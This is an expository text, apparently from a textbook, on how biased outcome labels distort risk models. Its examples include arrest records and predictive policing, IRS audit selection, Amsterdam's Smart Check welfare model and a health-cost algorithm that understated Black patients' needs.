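Leaving wrongful arrests aside, a person with recorded features x gets a new arrest only by committing an offence and then getting caught:

P(arrest | x) = P(offence | x) × P(caught | offence, x)

The last term is the detection rate. If it were 40% for everyone, a model trained on arrests would underestimate everyone's risk but still rank people correctly. The ranking goes wrong when detection varies with x.

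Suppose 1,000 people leave prison for each of two districts, and 200 in each group (20%) commit another offence. Police arrest half of those 200 in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the recorded rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. If a model fits these records perfectly, its predictions will be twice as high for the first district, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Testing the model on held-out arrest records won't reveal this error.

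Deleting the district from the file would help in this case. The model would then give all 2,000 people the same score of 7.5%, which is too low but treats them alike. An extra feature can therefore make a model worse. Deleting the district is not always enough, because most tools also count prior arrests, and someone in the first district is arrested twice as often as an equally active offender in the second.

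Wrongful arrests are the opposite error, because they put an offence on the record of someone who didn't commit one. They add another term to the arrest rate:

P(no offence | x) × P(arrest | no offence, x)

If police in the first district also wrongly arrest 1% of the 800 people who commit no offence, eight innocent people are recorded as reoffenders. These eight errors raise the recorded rate there from 10% to 10.8%, which is closer to the true 20%.

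A person's chance of arrest depends on how many offences they commit as well as on the detection rate per offence. Suppose police solve 10% of offences in one city and 20% in another. Someone who commits a single offence is twice as likely to be arrested in the second city. If each offence carries an independent risk, someone who commits ten has a 65% chance of at least one arrest in the first city and 89% in the second. Differences in detection per offence therefore distort the rearrest label less for persistent offenders than for occasional ones.

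A developer who knew the detection rates could divide the arrest rates by them: 10% divided by 0.5 and 5% divided by 0.25 both give 20%. Tax authorities can estimate detection rates by auditing returns at random, but police can't pick residents at random and find out what they have done. Researchers have instead compared arrests with other counts of offences, taken from police files on unsolved crimes, surveys of victims, and surveys that ask people about their own lawbreaking.

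### Violent offences known to the police

Police usually hear about an assault or a robbery before they arrest anyone, and the victim can often describe the offender, so even an unsolved case leaves a record. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) uses such records from 16 US states for 2007 to 2016. It includes only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as either Black or white. This leaves 9,181 murders, 103,309 rapes, 101,133 robberies, 596,324 aggravated assaults and 2,669,399 simple assaults, the least serious of the five categories.

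In these records, police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. This is the opposite of a common worry about arrest data, that police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones. The gap was widest for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

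Most of the gap comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the recorded offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the recorded offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. Michigan has the same pattern, with an arrest rate of 20% in Detroit and 43% elsewhere.

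It is less clear why arrest rates are lower in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes when the victims are Black. Residents who distrust the police may also be less willing to help them. Fogliato and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but can't separate them, because the files don't record how much witnesses cooperated. Some of the variation may also come from differences in how departments record crimes, or from local laws that require an arrest in domestic violence cases.

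Whatever the cause, this difference in arrest rates would bias a statewide risk tool trained on arrests. Suppose 20% of people released in each city commit an assault that police hear about. At the arrest rates above, 5.2% of those released in Memphis and 10.8% in Nashville would be arrested for it. The tool would understate risk more in Memphis, which would tend to make Black defendants look safer relative to white ones. It would also understate the risk from people who commit rape, because police in these states made an arrest in only about 29% of known rapes, compared with 63% of aggravated assaults.

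A developer who corrected arrest labels using a single average estimate of the effect of race would make some labels worse, because the association between race and arrest varies across incidents. The researchers estimated it with a regression that accounted for the victim's age, sex and race, the weapon, the location and other details. White offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery and 3 to 4% higher odds for assault. But when the researchers refitted the regression to different mixes of incidents, the estimates changed size and sometimes sign. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but the association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black.

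These arrest rates are also probably too high, because the files contain only crimes that police knew about and recorded. Some departments may not have submitted cases that ended without an arrest, which would distort comparisons between cities. The files don't show which arrests were wrongful.

### Crimes that victims did not report

The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of US residents whether they have been victims of a crime and whether the police found out. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) uses 11,145 incidents from this survey to estimate how likely different kinds of violent crime are to reach the police. It then weights the offences in police files to account for unreported ones, so that an assault with a 50% chance of reaching the police counts as two.

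They estimated that police learned of about half of all violent offences other than murder, and made an arrest in about one in five. Police were slightly more likely to learn of offences by Black people (48%) than by white people (44%), but the difference was within the margin of error. The table gives the percentage of offences that led to an arrest, before and after adding the unreported ones.

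| Offence | Known to police: white offender | Known to police: Black offender | All offences: white offender | All offences: Black offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offences | 24% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 33% | 17% | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 56% | 40% | 34% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 50% | 38% | 22% | 18% |

Once the researchers also accounted for the circumstances of each crime, the racial differences almost disappeared for assaults and sex offences. For robbery, white offenders still had 23% higher odds of arrest. As in the earlier study, the estimates depended on which crimes were included.

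The public version of the survey gives little detail about where a crime happened, so the method assumes that a given kind of crime is equally likely to reach the police in, say, Memphis and Nashville if the locations share a few broad features. The estimates for sex offences are very imprecise, partly because so few victims report them. Still, using the survey raises the estimate of how many simple assaults by white offenders the label misses, from about half to nearly four in five.

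### Drug offences and drink-driving

People rarely report their own drug use to the police. Officers find most drug and traffic offences by stopping and searching people, so the detection rate depends heavily on whom they stop. Earlier research has found that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences.

Victim surveys don't capture these offences, but the National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks people about their own behaviour. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used it to estimate arrest rates among people who admitted to using drugs, selling drugs or driving under the influence. Among these people, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested.

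Differences in arrest rates can distort risk scores. Suppose police arrest one man for 10% of his offences and another for 20%. If each has two arrests, the first has probably committed about 20 offences and the second about 10. A tool that counts arrests gives them the same score, and an audit that compares people with equal arrest records will reveal no problem. If both men have committed 20 offences, the first will have about two arrests and the second about four, so the second will get a higher score.

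To make that second comparison, Zilka and colleagues took the records of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, and estimated how many offences were missing. For each type of crime and each group defined by age, sex and race, they divided the number of arrests by the arrest rate in national surveys. They then distributed the undetected offences at random among people in the group, giving more to those with arrests for the same crime.

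They applied four deployed risk tools to these people. Black people scored higher than white people of similar age, sex and arrest history, by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's full range. When they matched people on reconstructed offences instead, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0%. The violent crimes in the police files above showed the opposite pattern, but drug and drink-driving offences are so numerous that they strongly affect a record that counts all arrests.

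These larger figures depend heavily on guesswork. The arrest rates come from national surveys and may not hold in Harris County. No dataset shows what share of undetected offences people with arrest records commit, or how those offences are spread among people with different arrest histories. The researchers tried a range of values for both, and the gap between Black and white people persisted. The comparison between Hispanic and white people was much less stable. Because two people with the same past offences may differ in their future risk, the study measures how arrest records distort scores for people with similar offending histories, and only indirectly how wrong the predictions are.

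### Violent arrest as a compromise

Because drug arrests depend so much on police attention, some researchers evaluate risk tools only against arrests for violent crime. Supporters argue that police have less discretion over arrests for violence. They also point out that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matches victims' descriptions of their attackers. The Bureau of Justice Statistics made one such comparison in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (2021). The 16-state records support them on one point, showing no general tendency to arrest Black offenders more often for violence.

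However, a match between two national totals can hide large errors that cancel out. If police arrest too few Black offenders in Memphis and too many somewhere else, the national shares can look right while the labels in both places are wrong. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that arrest is a biased measure even of violent offending, because detection varies so much by place and type of crime.

Changing the label also leaves the features unchanged. One of the four tools in the Harris County study predicts only violent arrests, but its gap between Black and white people still rose from 0.9 to 4.7 points when the researchers matched people on offences. The gap for its sister tool, which predicts arrests of any kind, rose more, from 1.1 to 7.1 points.

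On this evidence, arrest for a violent offence is a better label than arrest for any offence for comparing racial groups within one police department's area. But it is a poor label for comparing people across cities, or for comparing someone likely to commit rape with someone likely to commit assault.

### How patrols shape the record

The detection rate depends partly on where officers spend their time. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, tracked the phones of 9,833 likely patrol officers in 21 large US cities during 2017. Officers spent 3.6% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional 10 percentage points in its share of Black residents, even after the researchers accounted for income, homicides and other local conditions. In the six cities with usable arrest data, police presence statistically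 explained 57% of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. The rest reflected more arrests per hour of police time. These findings are correlational, and police may have had reasons for their patrols that the data don't capture.

Predictive policing software can strengthen the link between patrols and records. It forecasts crime for places instead of people, and police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known systems, divided a city into squares 500 feet wide and computed an expected crime rate for each:

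λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run crime rate and each tᵢ is the time of a recorded crime. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by an amount that θ controls, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. Its input is recorded crime, so if officers record more crime in the squares they visit, the software will send them back.

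In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared estimated drug use with drug arrests in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use by applying national survey answers to a simulated population with Oakland's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even across neighbourhoods, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. Under its selections, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

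That result shows that bias in the records passes into the forecasts even without a feedback loop. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places the software had already selected. This result depends on the 20% assumption, and the simulation can't show whether real patrols find that much more crime.

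*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why the loop occurs. In its simplest model, a police department has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

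If crime is equally common in both districts, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting mix and early luck, so the department never learns that the districts are the same. If an officer's visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B's share of visits approaches 100% in the long run, although it should be only about 52%. B gains slightly more balls at first, which leads to more visits and then more balls. The process doesn't correct itself, because the department learns about A only by going there.

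Real police records also include crimes that residents report, regardless of where the officer is. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries get equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues sends the officer to B on about 53.6% of days in this example, very close to the correct share. If the crime rates were 10% and 20%, B would get 73% of visits instead of the correct 67%. Reports therefore prevent runaway feedback but leave some distortion, provided that residents in both districts report crimes at the same rate.

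The proposed repair is to discard some of the discovered crimes from the data. If police spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the repair discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, 100 days might produce nine discoveries in A and one in B. An average of 0.9 would remain from each, so the two districts would look the same again. This works like the standard weighting for uneven selection, and in simulations it stopped the feedback loop in both the urn model and PredPol.

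The repair corrects for how often police visit a district, but not for the share of crimes they notice once there. If two districts have equal crime, but officers notice half of it in one and a quarter in the other, discarding records in proportion to visits will still make the first appear to have twice as much crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovery and reporting rates no longer reflect true crime rates.

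### Tests on real patrols

One objection to the Oakland study is that PredPol relied on crime reports instead of arrests and did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included drug incidents that hadn't led to an arrest, and that the researchers had chosen drug crime because a survey existed to check it against. Residents' reports can also be biased, since some communities call the police more than others. The investigative news outlet The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not involve any predictions that police had actually used.

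*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small areas to patrol. The map came from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, and officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which are mostly recorded because victims report them.

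The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. Total arrests in each division hardly changed, but arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days. The algorithm had picked areas with more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were the same or lower.

This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests much more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either pattern was fair, because the analysts worked from the same city's crime records, and Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. Inside the target areas, police made only 20 arrests of white people on analyst days and 32 on algorithm days, so the study could have missed a moderate change in racial shares. The Markup reports that PredPol's founders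 did the research themselves.

Jabri's independent study of a working PredPol system, *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), found a less reassuring result. It used data from a large US jurisdiction that changed its settings in November 2019 to add two kinds of burglary to the forecast. Officers then received a new set of target areas, but the software kept computing the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare areas that the old settings selected before the change, when officers saw them, with areas that the same settings selected afterwards, when officers did not.

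Sending officers to an area reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas per shift, or nearly 30%. Traffic incidents appeared to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Arrests of white people for serious violence fell, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion, so the racial disparity widened. Black people were also disproportionately arrested in traffic incidents.

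These results suggest that patrols don't always create a runaway loop. If patrols prevent car thefts, fewer are recorded where the software predicted the most, and the next forecast for that area falls. That forecast is too low, because the record understates how many thefts would have happened without the patrols, just as the tutored students' results understated their risk of failing. Extra patrols do raise the count of offences that officers discover themselves, such as traffic violations. Counts based on calls to the police can rise too. Reports of gunfire, which PredPol used as an input, rose sharply when officers were sent to an area, perhaps because residents were more willing to call or because officers heard the shots.

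The direction of the bias also depends on the city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran PredPol's method on 2019–2020 crime records from Baltimore and compared it with conventional maps of crime hot spots. Both produced feedback loops over 300 simulated days. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. The simulated patrols mostly concentrated in white neighbourhoods.

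Police still use such systems. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, cites a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police as a deployed example. The concerns it lists about this kind of software include feedback loops and the use of arrest as a proxy for offending.

The fix that Ensign and colleagues propose would require a police force to know how often its officers visited each area. According to Chen and colleagues, few US departments keep detailed records of where their officers go. The jurisdiction in Jabri's study didn't track its patrol cars, so Jabri knew where the software had directed officers but not whether they went.

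## Tax and welfare fraud: random checks against ordinary investigations

A tax authority, unlike the police, can choose people by lottery and check what they have done. In the United States, taxpayers work out what they owe and report it on a yearly tax return. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small share of these returns by asking for evidence and correcting any errors. The true outcome is how much tax a person has underpaid, and the label is the auditor's correction.

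Most audits are a poor source of labels because the IRS examines returns that it already suspects. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports about 780,000 of these "operational" audits out of 148 million returns for tax year 2014. If the recorded features don't capture what made the audited returns look suspicious, a model trained on them will overestimate how common errors are in unaudited returns.

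Operational audits also measure underpayment badly. They usually cover only a few items, so an auditor who checks whether a taxpayer can claim a child may never look at the taxpayer's business income. About 70% are done by mail, and the IRS generally rejects the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, cite a study of mail audits of low-income workers. In up to 75% of those audits, the IRS found against taxpayers because they hadn't replied, the letter hadn't reached them or their evidence was insufficient, though some of them may have been entitled to the money.

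### Audits by lottery

The IRS also runs the National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns whether or not anything looks wrong. The first round covered about 47,000 returns for tax year 2001, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2003). Between 2010 and 2014 the programme audited roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year.

As Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, the IRS divides taxpayers into classes by income and claimed credits, splits each class into strata, and draws returns at random within each stratum. It samples a larger share of high earners, who are few but owe a lot of tax, and then corrects for this with the same kind of weights as in the restaurant example. If it audits one in 5,000 ordinary taxpayers and one in 200 high earners, each audited return represents 5,000 taxpayers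 in the first group and 200 in the second.

The lottery removes the selection gap, apart from chance variation. Research audits also narrow the measurement gap, because auditors go through nearly every line of the return. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. These studies cite an estimate of about $440 billion a year. The IRS also uses the research audit results to train its long-standing scoring model for ordinary audits, and deliberately leaves out data from operational audits.

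All of this depends on the selection actually being random. In 2022 a news outlet questioned whether the IRS had chosen the returns of James Comey and Andrew McCabe, both former heads of the FBI, at random. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA, 2022) investigated and concluded that the original samples for 2017 and 2019 were random, with controls that made it hard to target a particular person. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka summarises the findings in *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed But Not Politically Motivated* (2022).

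### Counting errors or counting money

A developer with good audit results still has to decide what the label should count. One option is a yes-or-no label for whether the taxpayer made a significant error. Another is the number of dollars underpaid. Leaving aside people who overpay, the two are related:

expected underpayment = probability of an error × average size of an error

A taxpayer with a 90% chance of a $300 error has an expected underpayment of $270. For a taxpayer with a 40% chance of a $10,000 error, the expected underpayment is $4,000. A model that predicts the chance of an error ranks the first taxpayer above the second, and a model that predicts the amount underpaid reverses the order.

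Black and colleagues compared the two labels on about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and had each model select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years. Only 3.5% of the audits selected by the model that predicted errors above $200 would have found no significant error, but they would have brought in $3.05 billion a year. The model that predicted the dollar amount of the error would have brought in $10.22 billion a year, but it would have audited many more compliant people, with 23.3% of its audits finding no significant error.

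The two models also selected different people for audit. The highest earners had the highest error rate and the largest average underpayment, yet the error-predicting model selected nobody from the top fifth by income. It concentrated on people with low and middle incomes, whose errors were easier to predict. The dollar-predicting model shifted audits towards high earners. A simpler error-predicting model, similar to those the IRS has long used, was less accurate than the random forest but would have found twice as much money.

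These figures assume a fixed number of audits. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million and chose the audits with the highest return per dollar, nearly all of the audits were of low-income taxpayers, whichever label they had used. Audits of the top tenth by income cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Some of that difference arises because the IRS chooses to audit poorer people by mail and treat a failure to reply as an admission.

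### Racial disparities in audits

Elzayn and colleagues used both kinds of audit to study racial disparities. They used operational audits of 2014 returns to measure who gets audited, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 to estimate what would have happened under different selection rules.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. If 12% of taxpayers are Black, and a particular combination of names and neighbourhood is four times as common among them as among everyone else, a taxpayer with that combination has a 35% chance of being Black. The method calculates how common each combination is by assuming that the three characteristics are independent within each racial group, which is probably not quite true.

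They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first method counts the taxpayer above as 35% of a Black taxpayer and 65% of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second method fits a line to audit rates at different probabilities and takes the difference between its values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if people with typically Black names or neighbourhoods face more audits whatever their race, perhaps because they are poorer. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked the conditions on about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose voter records stated their race, and both held.

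The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else. In the researchers' preferred breakdown, 70 to 73% of the gap was due to unequal audit rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers worth up to $6,143 in 2014, depending on income and number of children. Other breakdowns put this share anywhere from 32 to 83%.

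Selection for these audits is mostly automated and doesn't use race. Black claimants faced more audits than others at every level of underpayment, so underpayment alone doesn't explain their higher audit rate. Elzayn and colleagues looked for another explanation by simulating different selection rules on data from the random audits of credit claimants. Each rule selected the top 1.45% of returns, the actual audit rate for this group. The table uses the first method of estimating race.

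| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Total underpaid tax, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Total underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Changing the label reversed the racial disparity in audit selection. A model that predicted all underpaid tax selected Black claimants less often than other claimants, while one that predicted only wrongly claimed credits selected them more than twice as often. Both models predicted dollar amounts and were trained on the same audits.

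The two labels lead to the selection of returns with different mistakes. A wrongly claimed credit can cost the government at most the credit's maximum value, but hidden business income has no such limit. If returns had been selected with perfect knowledge of total underpayment, 86% would have understated business income, and the people who hid the most were disproportionately not Black. If they had been selected with perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits, 80% would have claimed a dependant who didn't qualify, usually a child. Such errors appeared on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The rules may contribute to this difference, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner and supports the partner's child generally can't claim that child.

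Switching to a yes-or-no label had no consistent effect on the racial disparity. A model that predicted whether an error exceeded $100 selected relatively more Black claimants than the dollar model when the target was all underpaid tax, but relatively fewer when the target was wrongly claimed credits. The disparity depended much more on which kind of underpayment the label included than on whether the label recorded an error or a dollar amount.

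The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, so the simulation can't prove that this label caused the real disparity, but the evidence that it did is fairly strong. About three quarters of the audited credit claims came through a programme whose stated purpose is to find people who don't qualify for credits, and the real audit rates resemble those produced by the model that predicts wrongly claimed credits.

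Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap, which was 1.1 percentage points with perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits and 1.7 points with predictions. One possible source of these errors is the birth records that the IRS uses to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The records lacked the father's details for 54% of Black claimants' returns and 37% of others', which makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is claiming his own child.

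Predicting total underpayment would raise the IRS's audit costs nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. An audit of a credit claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but with its current staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

### What random audits miss

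Choosing audits at random doesn't help if auditors can't find the unreported income. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people at most income levels had failed to report about 4 to 5% of their true income, compared with only 0.6% for the top 0.01% of earners.

Random audits underestimated tax evasion by the very rich, so their results aren't evidence that this group is unusually honest. For the top 0.01%, they put unpaid tax below 0.05% of the amount owed. Operational audits covered about 17% of the group each year. Even if everyone the IRS didn't audit had paid in full, the unpaid tax found in those audits would have been 1.2% of what the whole group owed.

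Hidden foreign accounts are one reason. From 2008 the US government pressured foreign banks and offered reduced penalties to people who came forward, which produced lists of taxpayers who had probably been evading tax. Guyton and colleagues looked for people on those lists who had earlier been randomly audited. After auditors began checking for undeclared foreign accounts, they audited 41 taxpayers who later disclosed an account in a tax haven for the first time, and caught fewer than five of them. The sample is small, but the lists included close to 7% of the top 0.01% of earners, far more than the random audits suggested.

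Random audits of individuals also missed unreported income from private businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns, because auditors checked the owner's return but usually not the firm's books. A separate programme that audited such firms at random found that about 20% of net business income was unreported, five times as much as the audits of individuals had found.

The IRS corrects for income that auditors miss using a method called detection-controlled estimation, which relies on differences in how much auditors find. Suppose thorough auditors find $900 per return and their colleagues find $600 on similar returns. The colleagues are then missing at least a third of the unreported income. Official estimates that use this method put unreported income at 11% of true income, compared with the 4% that auditors found. But the method can't reveal a scheme that even the best auditors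 can't detect.

Guyton and colleagues therefore added separate estimates for foreign accounts and private businesses, under cautious, middle and high assumptions. Total unreported income rose by 11 to 29%. The share belonging to the top 1% of earners, 11.4% in the random audits alone, rose by 9 to 33 percentage points. The range is wide because there is little direct evidence, but even the lower end would nearly double the share.

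A model trained on these random audits would predict that the richest taxpayers owe almost no extra tax. This problem affects Elzayn and colleagues' results much less, because they concern people claiming a credit for low and middle earners.

### The cost of random audits

Random audits also find less money and burden more people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues measured both effects in a simulation that treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and allowed 600 audits a year. Audits of randomly chosen returns found $12.7 million over the period, and 53% of them found no significant error. Audits of only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found $43.6 million, and 37% of them found no significant error.

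The targeted strategy was much worse at estimating the average underpayment across all taxpayers, with a bias of 16%. Reserving 10% of the audits for random selection cut the bias to about 6% and reduced the money found by only about 5%.

Henderson and colleagues propose mixing random and targeted selection more thoroughly. Their method sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, chooses the riskier groups more often, and picks returns at random within each group. Because the IRS would know every return's chance of selection, it could weight the results as it does for the stratified sample. One version found $41.5 million and its estimates had almost no bias, but they varied about twice as much as those from a fully random sample. Another version found $1 million less but produced steadier estimates.

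The simulation supports random audits more strongly as a way to measure underpayment than as a way to find more of it. Pure targeting brought in at least as much money as any other strategy, but it benefited from some random selection, because every strategy began with two years of random audits and chose from a pool that the IRS had drawn at random.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam trained a model called Smart Check on past welfare investigations instead of a random sample. The model, which the city describes in a public register of algorithms, used 15 pieces of information about a benefits application to predict whether it needed further investigation. A city employee then checked the flagged applications.

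These labels have much the same weaknesses as operational audits. They exist only for people the city investigated, and they record what investigators decided, which may be wrong about whether someone committed fraud.

Amsterdam tested the model for bias by age, country of birth and nationality, among other characteristics. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by three news organisations, early tests showed bias and the city revised the model. When it tried the new version on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project. MIT Technology Review, one of the three organisations, reported that the pilot showed the system was neither fair nor effective.

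Faulty labels may not fully explain the failure. But Amsterdam could not have learned from tests on past investigations how the model would treat applicants unlike those the city had already investigated. Investigating a random sample of applications to the same standard would have given the city labels for such people, but it would also have subjected many who had done nothing wrong to intrusive checks.

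## Health care: spending used as a measure of need

Amsterdam had no labels for welfare applicants it had never investigated. A health insurer rarely has that problem, because it records what every member's care cost last year, even if the amount was zero. When spending is the label, S equals 1 for every patient, so there is no selection gap, but the measurement gap remains. In the best-known case that gap was large, even though the hospital already had better measures of its patients' health on file.

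### The programme and its score

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Enrolled patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide which patients to enrol. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

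*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The health system automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

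The tool's features came from the previous year's insurance claims, which list a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developer left out race. The label was the total cost of the patient's care in the following year, and the health system treated the resulting score as a measure of need.

The programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most from it. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, so they use need as a proxy for benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues keep that assumption and ask only whether the score measures need.

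### Accurate about cost, wrong about health

A score R is calibrated between two groups if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[outcome | R, Black] = E[outcome | R, White]

A score can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another.

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
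| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score had costs that differed by only 3 or 4%, so a developer who checked the model against the costs it was trained to predict would have found almost no racial bias. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

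Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their average blood sugar, measured by the HbA1c test, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research links to 30% higher mortality.

To estimate how many Black patients the score was excluding, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the threshold, one at a time, with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual chronic conditions, which a real model can only predict, so the 46.5% measures how large the bias was, and a new model would be unlikely to reach it.

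### Why equally sick patients cost different amounts

Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

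If spending per illness differs between groups, a score can't be calibrated for both cost and health. Suppose a year of treatment costs $2,500 per condition for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients. A score that correctly predicts cost then ranks a White patient with four conditions equally with a Black patient with five, because each costs $10,000. A better algorithm would predict cost more precisely but still rank them equally.

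Insurance doesn't remove every barrier to care. Patients may lack transport, time off work or childcare. Black patients also have less trust in the health system, which some researchers attribute to past abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Doctors' attitudes also affect care. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The study of the score can't show how much each of these causes contributes to the $1,801.

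In testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer argued that the error extends beyond race, because a cost label also understates the needs of poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and of anyone else who gets less care than they need.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, using the same features and method but different labels. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of held-out patients each model scored highest.

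| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

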